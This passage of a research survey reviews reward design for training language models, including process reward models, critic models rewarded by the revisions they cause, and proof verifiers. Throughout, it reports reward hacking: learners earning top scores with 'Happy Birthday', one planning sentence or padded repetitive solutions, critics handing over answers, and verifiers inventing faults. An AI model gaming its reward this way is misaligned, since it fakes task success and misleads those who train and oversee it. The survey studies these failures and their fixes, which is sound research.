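PURE gives the worst step's score to that step and to every step before it, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each step's score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, so the rest of the training code can add up rewards as before.

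Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. In one solution from training, the opening steps planned the work and scored well, while the later steps contained mistakes. Summing made the plan more likely and the attempt to carry it out less likely, so Qwen increasingly planned without solving.

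With the minimum, the learner reached 49.3 without training on any checked answers, compared with 48.3 for training on checked answers alone. It needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. But gaming returned around update 270, when the step rewards rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The learner had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to leave the answer empty. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

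A badly chosen baseline caused another failure. The researchers first compared a solution's rewards with the average reward per step in other solutions, which penalised solutions with more steps. The learner began putting the whole solution into one very long step, which left no separate steps to score. Calculating the baseline over tokens avoided this.

### High scores and wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition maths problems with GRPO, using two public process reward models in separate runs. Rewards passed 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

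The two reward models led to opposite kinds of bad answer. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success, and the solution's score is the score of its last step. The learner trained with it wrote elaborate reasoning that was wrong. The Qwen model checks for errors, and the solution's score is its lowest step score. Within 100 updates, the learner trained with it was getting the maximum reward for a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no errors, so scoring by the lowest step did not penalise it, and the learner's accuracy fell to zero.

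To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers had another model reword the trained learner's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Rewording removed 0.169, or 43% of the gain, so that share came from style. The other 57% remained, but accuracy was so low that it can't be attributed to better reasoning either.

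Tests on ordinary text would not have predicted this. When the researchers reworded existing solutions, the scores from the Qwen model and a larger Skywork model usually changed by less than 0.1. The sensitivity to style appeared after a learner had trained for a full run to raise its scores.

The problems were far too hard for such a small learner, which might have gained little from checked answers either. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much learning the step scores prevented, only that their rise was not evidence of learning. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) reports the same divergence in models that write text by gradually filling in a masked answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several other studies in which learners wrote needless steps or almost none.

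### Guidance that fades out

Step scores may help more on long tasks, where a single verdict covers dozens of decisions. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Three of the four task types (choosing, ordering and trimming shots) were fairly short. The fourth, Fine Cut, added sound and transitions and took the untrained model 87 turns on average.

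A turn is one action by the model, such as inspecting some frames. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn, and the training advantage combined this score with the outcome:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares the outcome of attempt $i$ with other attempts at the same task, and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares turn $t$ with the same turn in those attempts. In one run, the process weight $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next 10, and remained there.

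| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process weight decayed to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The judge rewarded looking at footage and checking one's work, so the learner did more and more of both and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Decaying the weight kept much of this careful behaviour but let the outcome reward determine how much of it the learner did.

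Most of the benefit came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, the decayed run averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. The researchers suggest that Fine Cut may have benefited more because the untrained model's attempts at it contained a more even mix of good and bad turns, which an outcome reward can't distinguish.

The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers chose when to start the decay after watching the fixed-weight run deteriorate, and a developer with a new task would not know the right moment in advance. The Fine Cut score also came entirely from AI judges. These judges used a different model from the process judge, but both models belong to the Gemini family and may share some preferences.

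### Which repairs hold up

Anchoring the reward to checked answers has the most support, provided the answers carry enough weight. Gao and colleagues used checked answers from the start, but step scores adding up to 146 outweighed them. Cheng and colleagues combined minimum scoring with checked answers for only a tenth of the problems. Training stayed stable, and the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.3 to 53.3. Almost all of that increase came from one test of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, so the gain in stability is better established than the gain in ability. Two other base models improved by 2 and 3 points.

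*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) ties the reward more strictly to the final answer in an experiment on a problem whose answer is 117. A right answer gets a base reward of 1 and a known near miss, 118, gets 0.6, whatever the process score. The process score counts only for other answers, and a solution that repeats itself without reaching 117 loses 0.3. This keeps step scores from outweighing the answer, but it requires someone to know the answer and the likely near misses.

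Checking the answer can also miss bad work. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in one run, the learner started producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to mark repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the learner then produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

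Minimum scoring takes little compute and removes the reward for padding, but it delays gaming more than it prevents it. It also needs a separate check that the learner has attempted the problem. Decaying the process reward limits the time a learner has to exploit the judge, but it only makes sense if another reward can take over. Where no outcome can be checked, turning off the process reward would leave the learner with nothing to learn from.

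Retraining the reward model on new labels is the most obvious fix and the least tested. A reward model that was never trained on "Happy Birthday" as a solution could learn to reject it, and sampled completions make new labels fairly easy to produce. Cheng and colleagues call for retraining the reward model alongside the learner, and Setlur and colleagues expect an updated prover to work better than their fixed one, but neither group tried it. Lightman and colleagues retrained the small model that chose which solutions to label, but the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting reward models were no better.

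### Process rewards in current training

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. Rewarding correct final answers became the common way to train models for maths, where final answers are easier to check than individual steps. Process reward models are better established in search and ranking, where the model that writes the solutions doesn't learn to exploit their weaknesses.

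Researchers disagree about whether training needs explicit step scores. Zhao and colleagues cite Sullivan and Koller, who show that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward already contains an implicit process reward. If several answers in a group share an opening, their average result acts as a score for that opening. Zhao and colleagues also cite Pu and colleagues, who argue that outcome rewards are enough even for long tasks if the learner explores widely. But in other studies Zhao and colleagues cite, scores for individual turns helped models that use tools or operate software.

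The trailer experiment suggests that both sides could be right, depending on the length of the task. Outcome rewards did nearly as well as the best alternative on tasks of 30 to 40 turns, but fell well behind on tasks of more than 60. Process rewards are therefore most promising as temporary guidance on long tasks whose final result can be judged without them.

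## Critics rewarded for the revision they cause

A step score can show a learner where a solution went wrong, but not how to fix it. A written critique can do both if its reader can act on it, so some researchers base the critic's reward on the revision that follows. One model, the actor, attempts a problem, the critic comments on the attempt, and the actor revises it. In many of these experiments, researchers train only the critic, so the critic is the learner.

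Suppose the actor answers 5 + 2 × 3 with 21, and the critic writes four critiques. The actor revises that same answer once for each critique, and GRPO compares the results.

| Critique | Revised answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Check your work." | 21 | 0 | −1 |
| "5 + 2 is not 7." | 21 | 0 | −1 |
| "Multiplication comes before addition." | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| "The answer is 11." | 11 | 1 | 1 |

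This reward requires only a way to check the revised answer, not examples of good critiques. But it gives the last two critiques equal credit, even though only the third could help the actor with another sum.

### Corrected code as the reward

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic this way for programming problems, where unit tests check the revised program. Their method, CTRL, starts with the same 32-billion-parameter coding model as both actor and critic and trains only the critic.

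Useful critiques are rare at first, so CTRL begins with imitation. The model writes a critique using the program's test results, and the critic then learns to write the same critique without seeing those results. The second stage uses GRPO to reward critiques that lead to a working program.

Xie and colleagues describe a critic by two probabilities. One, $p_{cc}$, is the chance that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and the other, $p_{cw}$, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If the actor starts out correct with probability $p$, its chance after one revision is

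$$p'=p\,p_{cc}+(1-p)\,p_{cw}$$

If the actor's initial accuracy is $p=0.1$, a critic whose feedback keeps correct answers correct with probability 0.7 and fixes wrong ones with probability 0.15 raises accuracy to 0.205. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, accuracy rises to 0.36. A critic can therefore fail by missing errors or by leading the actor to change correct answers to wrong ones. The table shows both effects on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as percentages of all problems.

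| Critic | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same, three rounds of revision | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

Imitation made the critic more active without making it more useful overall. Reinforcement learning then increased the number of good corrections and removed most of the bad ones. Feedback from the trained critic helped the actor more than raw test results did, which brought the actor to only 8.97%. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger programmer than the critic.

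The critic also judged whether each program was correct. Its score for these judgments, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, when the critiques drew on true test results. The revision reward then raised it only to 69.1.

### Knowing when to leave an answer alone

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found that the revision reward alone can leave this judgement undeveloped. They trained critics on school maths problems with three versions of the reward. The first gave 1 if the revised answer was correct. The second was the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 for anything else.

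Under the first two rewards, critics became too cautious, protecting correct answers but fixing few wrong ones. Similar results are expected from these two rewards, because subtracting the same original score from every critique of an attempt leaves the average update unchanged. Under the third reward, critics became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but also spoiling correct ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

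Their repair has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 whenever its verdict on the original answer agrees with the checker, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, the objective for a critique $c$ is

$$R(y')+0.2\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\text{verdict in }c=R(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\kappa_1\,\|\,\kappa)$$

where $y$ is the original answer, $y'$ the revision and $R$ the checker. The last term penalises the critic $\kappa$ for drifting from $\kappa_1$, the critic at the end of the first stage. The table gives accuracy on MATH after revision, for actors and critics of two sizes.

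| Critic | 3B: accuracy | 3B: correct verdicts | 7B: accuracy | 7B: correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The improvement in verdicts is much larger than the improvement in final answers. Leaving out the first stage lowered the 3-billion-parameter actor's accuracy by 1 point, and leaving out the second lowered it by 2.7. The advice also seems to have improved. When the checker gave the verdicts and the critic gave only advice, the actor reached 53.3% with the Critique-RL critic and 50.2% with the CTRL critic. The gain was smaller on AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, where the 7-billion-parameter actor's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.8%. A critic trained only by imitation lowered it to 59.5%.

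*RefCritic* (2025) likewise rewards both correct judgement and successful revision. These methods all rely on tasks with checkable answers.

### A better critic or a better reviser

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied critiques of writing that has no answer key, such as essays and stories. They started with a controlled comparison on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a test of writing ability. They first replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, keeping the original text and the reviser the same. Then they replaced the reviser, keeping the text and the critique the same. An AI judge rated each critique without seeing the revision. All changes below are on a 10-point scale.

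| Change | Rating of the critique | How well the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

A critique's usefulness therefore depends on the model that has to carry it out. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter model revised a martial-arts story using critiques from two different critics. A critic of the same size suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of these changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic recommended redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue together. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, at 9.00 versus 8.33, but the reviser carried out only small parts of it. The reviser scored 3.50 for following the larger critic's critique,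 compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's.

The comparison doesn't show that critic quality is unimportant, because the larger critics' ratings were only slightly higher and large gains would have been surprising. Larger revisers might also have improved the text without any critique, and the comparison has no critique-free control to test this.

### Judging the critique and revision together

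Kim and colleagues designed a reward, TAISCORE, for critics that serve a particular actor. An AI judge reads the instruction, the original text, the critique and the revision. It gives each of these a score from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is specific, accurate, important and possible to act on;
- whether the revision follows the critique;
- whether the text improves in the respect the critique addressed;
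- whether the critique and revision stay true to the instruction.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The other four scores serve as reasoning before this final judgement, and the overall score is not their average. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the text improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

Training alternates between the critic and the actor. The critic writes four critiques of each text, the actor revises the text using each critique, and GRPO updates the critic based on the revisions' scores. The actor then revises new texts using the updated critic's feedback. A judge that doesn't see the critiques selects the revisions that beat the originals, and DPO trains the actor to prefer them. Three rounds raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench from 72.33 to 76.72.

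| Source of critiques for training the actor | WritingBench score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 72.33 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 75.18 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 |
| 8B critic trained on TAISCORE, then fixed | 75.96 |
| 8B critic and actor trained in turn | 76.72 |

Much of the rise came simply from training the actor on revisions. TAISCORE added only 0.33 points over the simpler revision reward, and alternating between training the actor and the critic added another 0.76 with the same total amount of data. But the methods ranked in the same order on the paper's two other benchmarks. Three people also compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which actor wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained alternately with its critic for 36 prompts and the actor trained with a fixed critic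 for 5.

Critics also helped an actor more when they had been trained with that actor. Critics trained with Qwen3-8B raised its score by 3.63 points. Those trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.75 points, and those trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it by 2.29.

The reward still depends on the judgement of a model, gpt-oss-120B. To check its judgements, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions using the same instructions. The two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs in which both had a preference. But an untrained critic wrote the critiques behind those revisions, so the check doesn't rule out that a critic could learn to game the judge during training. In Tiwari and colleagues' maths experiment, for example, a reward model's sensitivity to style became apparent only after a learner had trained against it.

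### Advice in the middle of a task

An agent works through a task in many steps and may need help before it has a finished answer to revise. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained critics to provide that help. Their method, Caddie, stops an agent at a random step and has the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues from the same point with each piece, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the agent eventually succeeds. This method doesn't require judging whether individual steps were right, which is hard when, for example, a search finds nothing but still rules out a possibility.

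In use, the agent can ask for advice up to three times per task and decides when to ask. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

| Critic | MuSiQue | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| Untrained, 4B | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, a much larger model, untrained as a critic | 29.1% | 30.2% |
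| Caddie, 4B | 46.9% | 49.7% |

The MuSiQue critic also helped agents it had never trained with. It raised Qwen3.8-27B from 46.6% to 55.9% and Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%. Advice from an untrained Kimi K3 critic lowered them to 41.1% and 30.2%, respectively. When the agents searched Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages, a critic trained for that setting produced smaller gains of 0.8 to 6.2 points for these two agents and a third new one.

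Advice could also hurt performance on new tasks. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. The drop is not much larger than the variation between runs. The critic trained on Wikipedia searches raised the rate slightly, to 49.8%.

An analysis of that second critic suggests why advice that helps one agent may not help another. The small agent tended to answer too early and gained most from suggestions to search further. The larger one tended to keep searching after it had the evidence and gained most from being told to answer. These are only associations, because the agents chose when to ask for advice. In a separate test of timing, with one fixed interruption, moving the advice from the third step to the fourth raised the small agent's success rate on MuSiQue from 17.8% to 30.9%.

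### Critics that go stale

If the actor trains too, its mistakes change and old advice becomes less useful. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the small agent itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, at 49.7%. The critic they had trained with the original agent now raised the score only to 51.7%, while a new critic, trained with the improved agent, raised it to 63.6%. On Wikipedia searches, however, the older critic did slightly better.

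In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) update the critic and actor together at every step. They had another model describe the actor's failures during training and found that the common causes changed. The critiques also became more specific. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share of critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, when 42% pointed to precise errors.

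They also repeated the training with a frozen critic. These are scores for a 4-billion-parameter actor:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | Science experiments | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic updated with the actor | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

In two of the four environments, using the frozen critic gave worse results than using no critic. However, the critic was apparently frozen from the start, so it had never been trained as a critic, and the gap can't be attributed to staleness alone.

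As the actor improves, there is less left to gain from each revision. Li and colleagues therefore reward the critic by

$$r=\ln\frac{1-s_0+0.1}{1-s_1+0.1}$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after revision, up to a maximum of 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. GRPO compares critiques of the same attempt, so $s_0$ cancels and the formula works by widening the gaps between the best revisions. Replacing it with the plain difference in scores cost 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on the science tasks. Both models still depend on the same external scorer, and Li and colleagues warn that the critic could learn to exploit its errors and pass them on to the actor.

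### When the critic gives away the answer

Rewarding a critic for the actor's success encourages it to solve the problem for the actor. Suppose the correct answer is 11, and the hint "multiplication comes before addition" leads the actor to it in seven revisions out of eight. The critic's average reward for that hint is 0.875. Writing "The answer is 11" earns it 1, because the actor then answers correctly every time. If the actor always copies the critic's answer, the critic's expected reward is its own accuracy on the problems.

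Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they tried their method on step-by-step maths. After a few hundred updates, the critic increasingly wrote solutions for the actor to follow. Their main remedy is to choose tasks whose answers depend on information the agent still has to gather, which makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. In one DeepDive example, the critic's feedback gave a paper title for the agent to return as its final answer, although the critic had been instructed not to complete the task. The agent had already found the title, so the feedback may have helped by prompting it to stop searching. The gains on new tasks, including simulated customer service, also suggest that the critic learned more than how to supply answers.

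A critic that has the answer key can reveal the answer without solving the problem. In one test, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deletes any remark that contains the reference answer if the student's own solution doesn't contain it. This filter would remove "the answer is 11", but perhaps not "work out 2 × 3 = 6, then add 5", which leaves the student almost nothing to do.

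A stronger check would be to test the actor on a similar problem without the critic. Sundaram and colleagues do something like this when they reward a problem-writer for its student's later progress.

### Credit for improvements it didn't cause

A critic can also earn a reward for improvements the actor would have made anyway. Kim and colleagues measured this before training the actor, by having Qwen3-8B revise the same texts with different feedback.

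| Feedback | Change in WritingBench score |
| --- | --- |
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different text | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's comments on this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement would have come without a critique. If the reward depends only on the revision, even a critique that is irrelevant or describes a nonexistent fault gets credit for that third. Comparing critiques of the same attempt helps, because the actor's own ability raises their rewards equally on average. But with only one revision per critique, a useless critique can still score higher than a useful one by luck.

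Polezhaev and colleagues tried two remedies. Averaging over five continuations for each piece of advice made training smoother but left the final result about the same. Subtracting the agent's success rate without advice seemed to help early in a run and then fell behind, though they tracked only 20 tasks. This subtraction, like subtracting the original score in Critique-RL, doesn't change the average update.

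TAISCORE has a judge check whether the critique caused the improvement. In the same test of direct revision, a critic trained with TAISCORE raised scores by 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for a critic rewarded only for better revisions. Li and colleagues checked afterwards whether critiques had caused the improvement. Late in training on WebShop, a second attempt raised the actor's score by 0.23 points without a critique and 7.54 with one. Another model judged that 95% of revisions late in training had fixed the problem the critique named, up from 75% early in training.

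### Filtering a weak critic's advice

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model to critique a stronger one. The critic can point out a missing condition or suggest checking a special case even if it can't solve the problem. A critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

The second test should reject an irrelevant critique that happened to precede a lucky correction. But "The answer is 11" could pass both tests, because it is relevant and leads to the right answer. The first test doesn't require any improvement, so a comment on an already correct answer passes if the answer stays correct. Jin and colleagues report no run without the filter or with only one of the two tests, so the filter's contribution is unknown. They also didn't reward the critic for passing, so training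 didn't push it to look for loopholes. And the first test only works when answers can be checked, which may not be possible for the hard problems where weak supervision matters most.

Their tests of bad critiques show why some filter is useful. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 answered 83.8% of questions correctly in at least one of 16 attempts. Revising with critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised this to 90.4%. When the researchers reused a single critique for all 16 attempts, choosing one that had spoiled a correct answer where they could, the figure was 83.3%. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the same procedure gave 77.8% without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with a harmful one. Most of the gain on IFEval may therefore have come from the second attempt itself, but the paper doesn't test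 revision without a critique.

### Help now and lasting learning

CTRL, Critique-RL and Caddie leave the actor's parameters unchanged, so their gains disappear when the critic is removed. Improving the actor itself requires training it with the revisions or the critiques. Kim and colleagues' actor kept its improvement after training on its own revisions. With a fixed critic, it scored 75.11 when revising with critiques and, after training, 75.96 when writing without them.

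Jin and colleagues instead train the strong model to give, without seeing a critique, the answer it would have given after seeing one. Its average accuracy without a critic rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

On MuSiQue, Polezhaev and colleagues found that training the small agent on the task helped slightly more than giving the original agent a critic. Combining the two worked best, but 13.9 points of the combined score depend on having the critic available.

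## Critics whose criticisms are checked

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Suppose a solution to 5 + 2 × 3 reads "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21," and the critic writes, "Wrong, because 7 × 3 is 20." The solution is wrong because it adds before multiplying, which the critique doesn't mention, and 7 × 3 is in fact 21. A reward for the verdict alone still gives the critique full marks, so training makes the invented reason more likely along with the correct verdict.

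AI judges often choose the better of two answers but give a flawed critique, as Lai and colleagues also found. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same answers. When the judges chose correctly, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In one example, a judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and called both factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

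The same mismatch was rare in maths problems, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a valid point that the human critic left out could count as a flaw.

### A verifier for proofs

Proofs need a critic because many have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training such a critic, called a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

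The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, and the verifier learned to predict their scores. If $s$ is the mathematician's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

A verifier that gives a worthless proof a score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5. The list of faults doesn't affect this reward, so a verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing faults that don't exist.

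Shao and colleagues then had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the stated faults exist and whether they justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its stated faults are invalid. Otherwise, it gets 0.5 if some of the faults are invalid, if it describes something inaccurately, or if its score doesn't match its findings. It gets 1 if it has none of these problems.

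This is an easier job than finding faults. To reject "7 × 3 is 20", the meta-verifier only has to do one multiplication. The verifier's new reward is

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The table applies this reward to a proof that deserves 0.5 because one step lacks a justification.

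| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the missing justification, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names only an invented fault, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the real fault and an invented one, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds no fault, scores 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The meta-verifier gives the last analysis a perfect grade because it is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score reward penalises a missed fault, and only if missing it changes the score. A verifier that finds one of three small gaps and gives the proof 0.5 still earns the full reward.

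Adding the meta-verifier raised the average grade of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier both gave these grades and supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier grades highly rather than better analyses.

### Training the proof writer

The proof writer starts as a copy of the verifier and trains with GRPO, using the verifier's score as the reward. At first it was a poor judge of its own work. When it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the self-assessment too. For a response in the right format, the reward is

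$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score for it, and $Z$ is the self-assessment the writer produces in text, which is graded on whether the faults it states are valid.

An honest assessment always raises the reward, but a better proof raises it more. If the proof is worthless, admitting this and naming real faults earns 0.24, while claiming success earns nothing. If the proof deserves 0.5, an honest assessment brings the total to 0.62 and a claim of perfection brings it to 0.50. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

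As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this vote, the proof gets that score.
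4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Repeating the analysis partly makes up for the meta-verifier's inability to detect faults that an analysis missed. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But the analyses all come from one model, which may miss some kinds of fault every time.

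For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the results.

| Competition | Result |
| --- | --- |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another |
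| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. These expert grades are better evidence than the meta-verifier's 0.96, but they reflect the whole system and a lot of search, so they don't show how much checking the stated faults contributed.

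### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI had worked on the same problem a year earlier, with people checking the critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 and trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used PPO to train the critic on the reward model's scores.

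Planting a bug gives the person ranking the critiques at least one fault known to be real. Contractors agreed with each other less when they ranked critiques of unedited programs, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse in automated tests.

People preferred model-written critiques to human reviewers' critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

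In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

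CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing faults. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the planted bug, but also the more likely it was to include a nonexistent or trivial one. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score}+c\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $c$ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but report more that don't exist. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data for a programming model, and it was too expensive to collect data and train a separate model for each setting.

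Pairing CriticGPT with a person improved the trade-off between thoroughness and invented faults. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented faults, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

Later methods are designed to check critiques without a person ranking each one. DeepSeek trains a meta-verifier to do this using expert grades. Wang and colleagues compare a model's critique with one a person has already written about the same answers.

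### Floods of criticism and repeated criticism

Wang and colleagues' judge receives a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer, plus a bonus if its critique is similar enough to the human one. It receives no reward if it chooses the wrong answer, however good its critique is.

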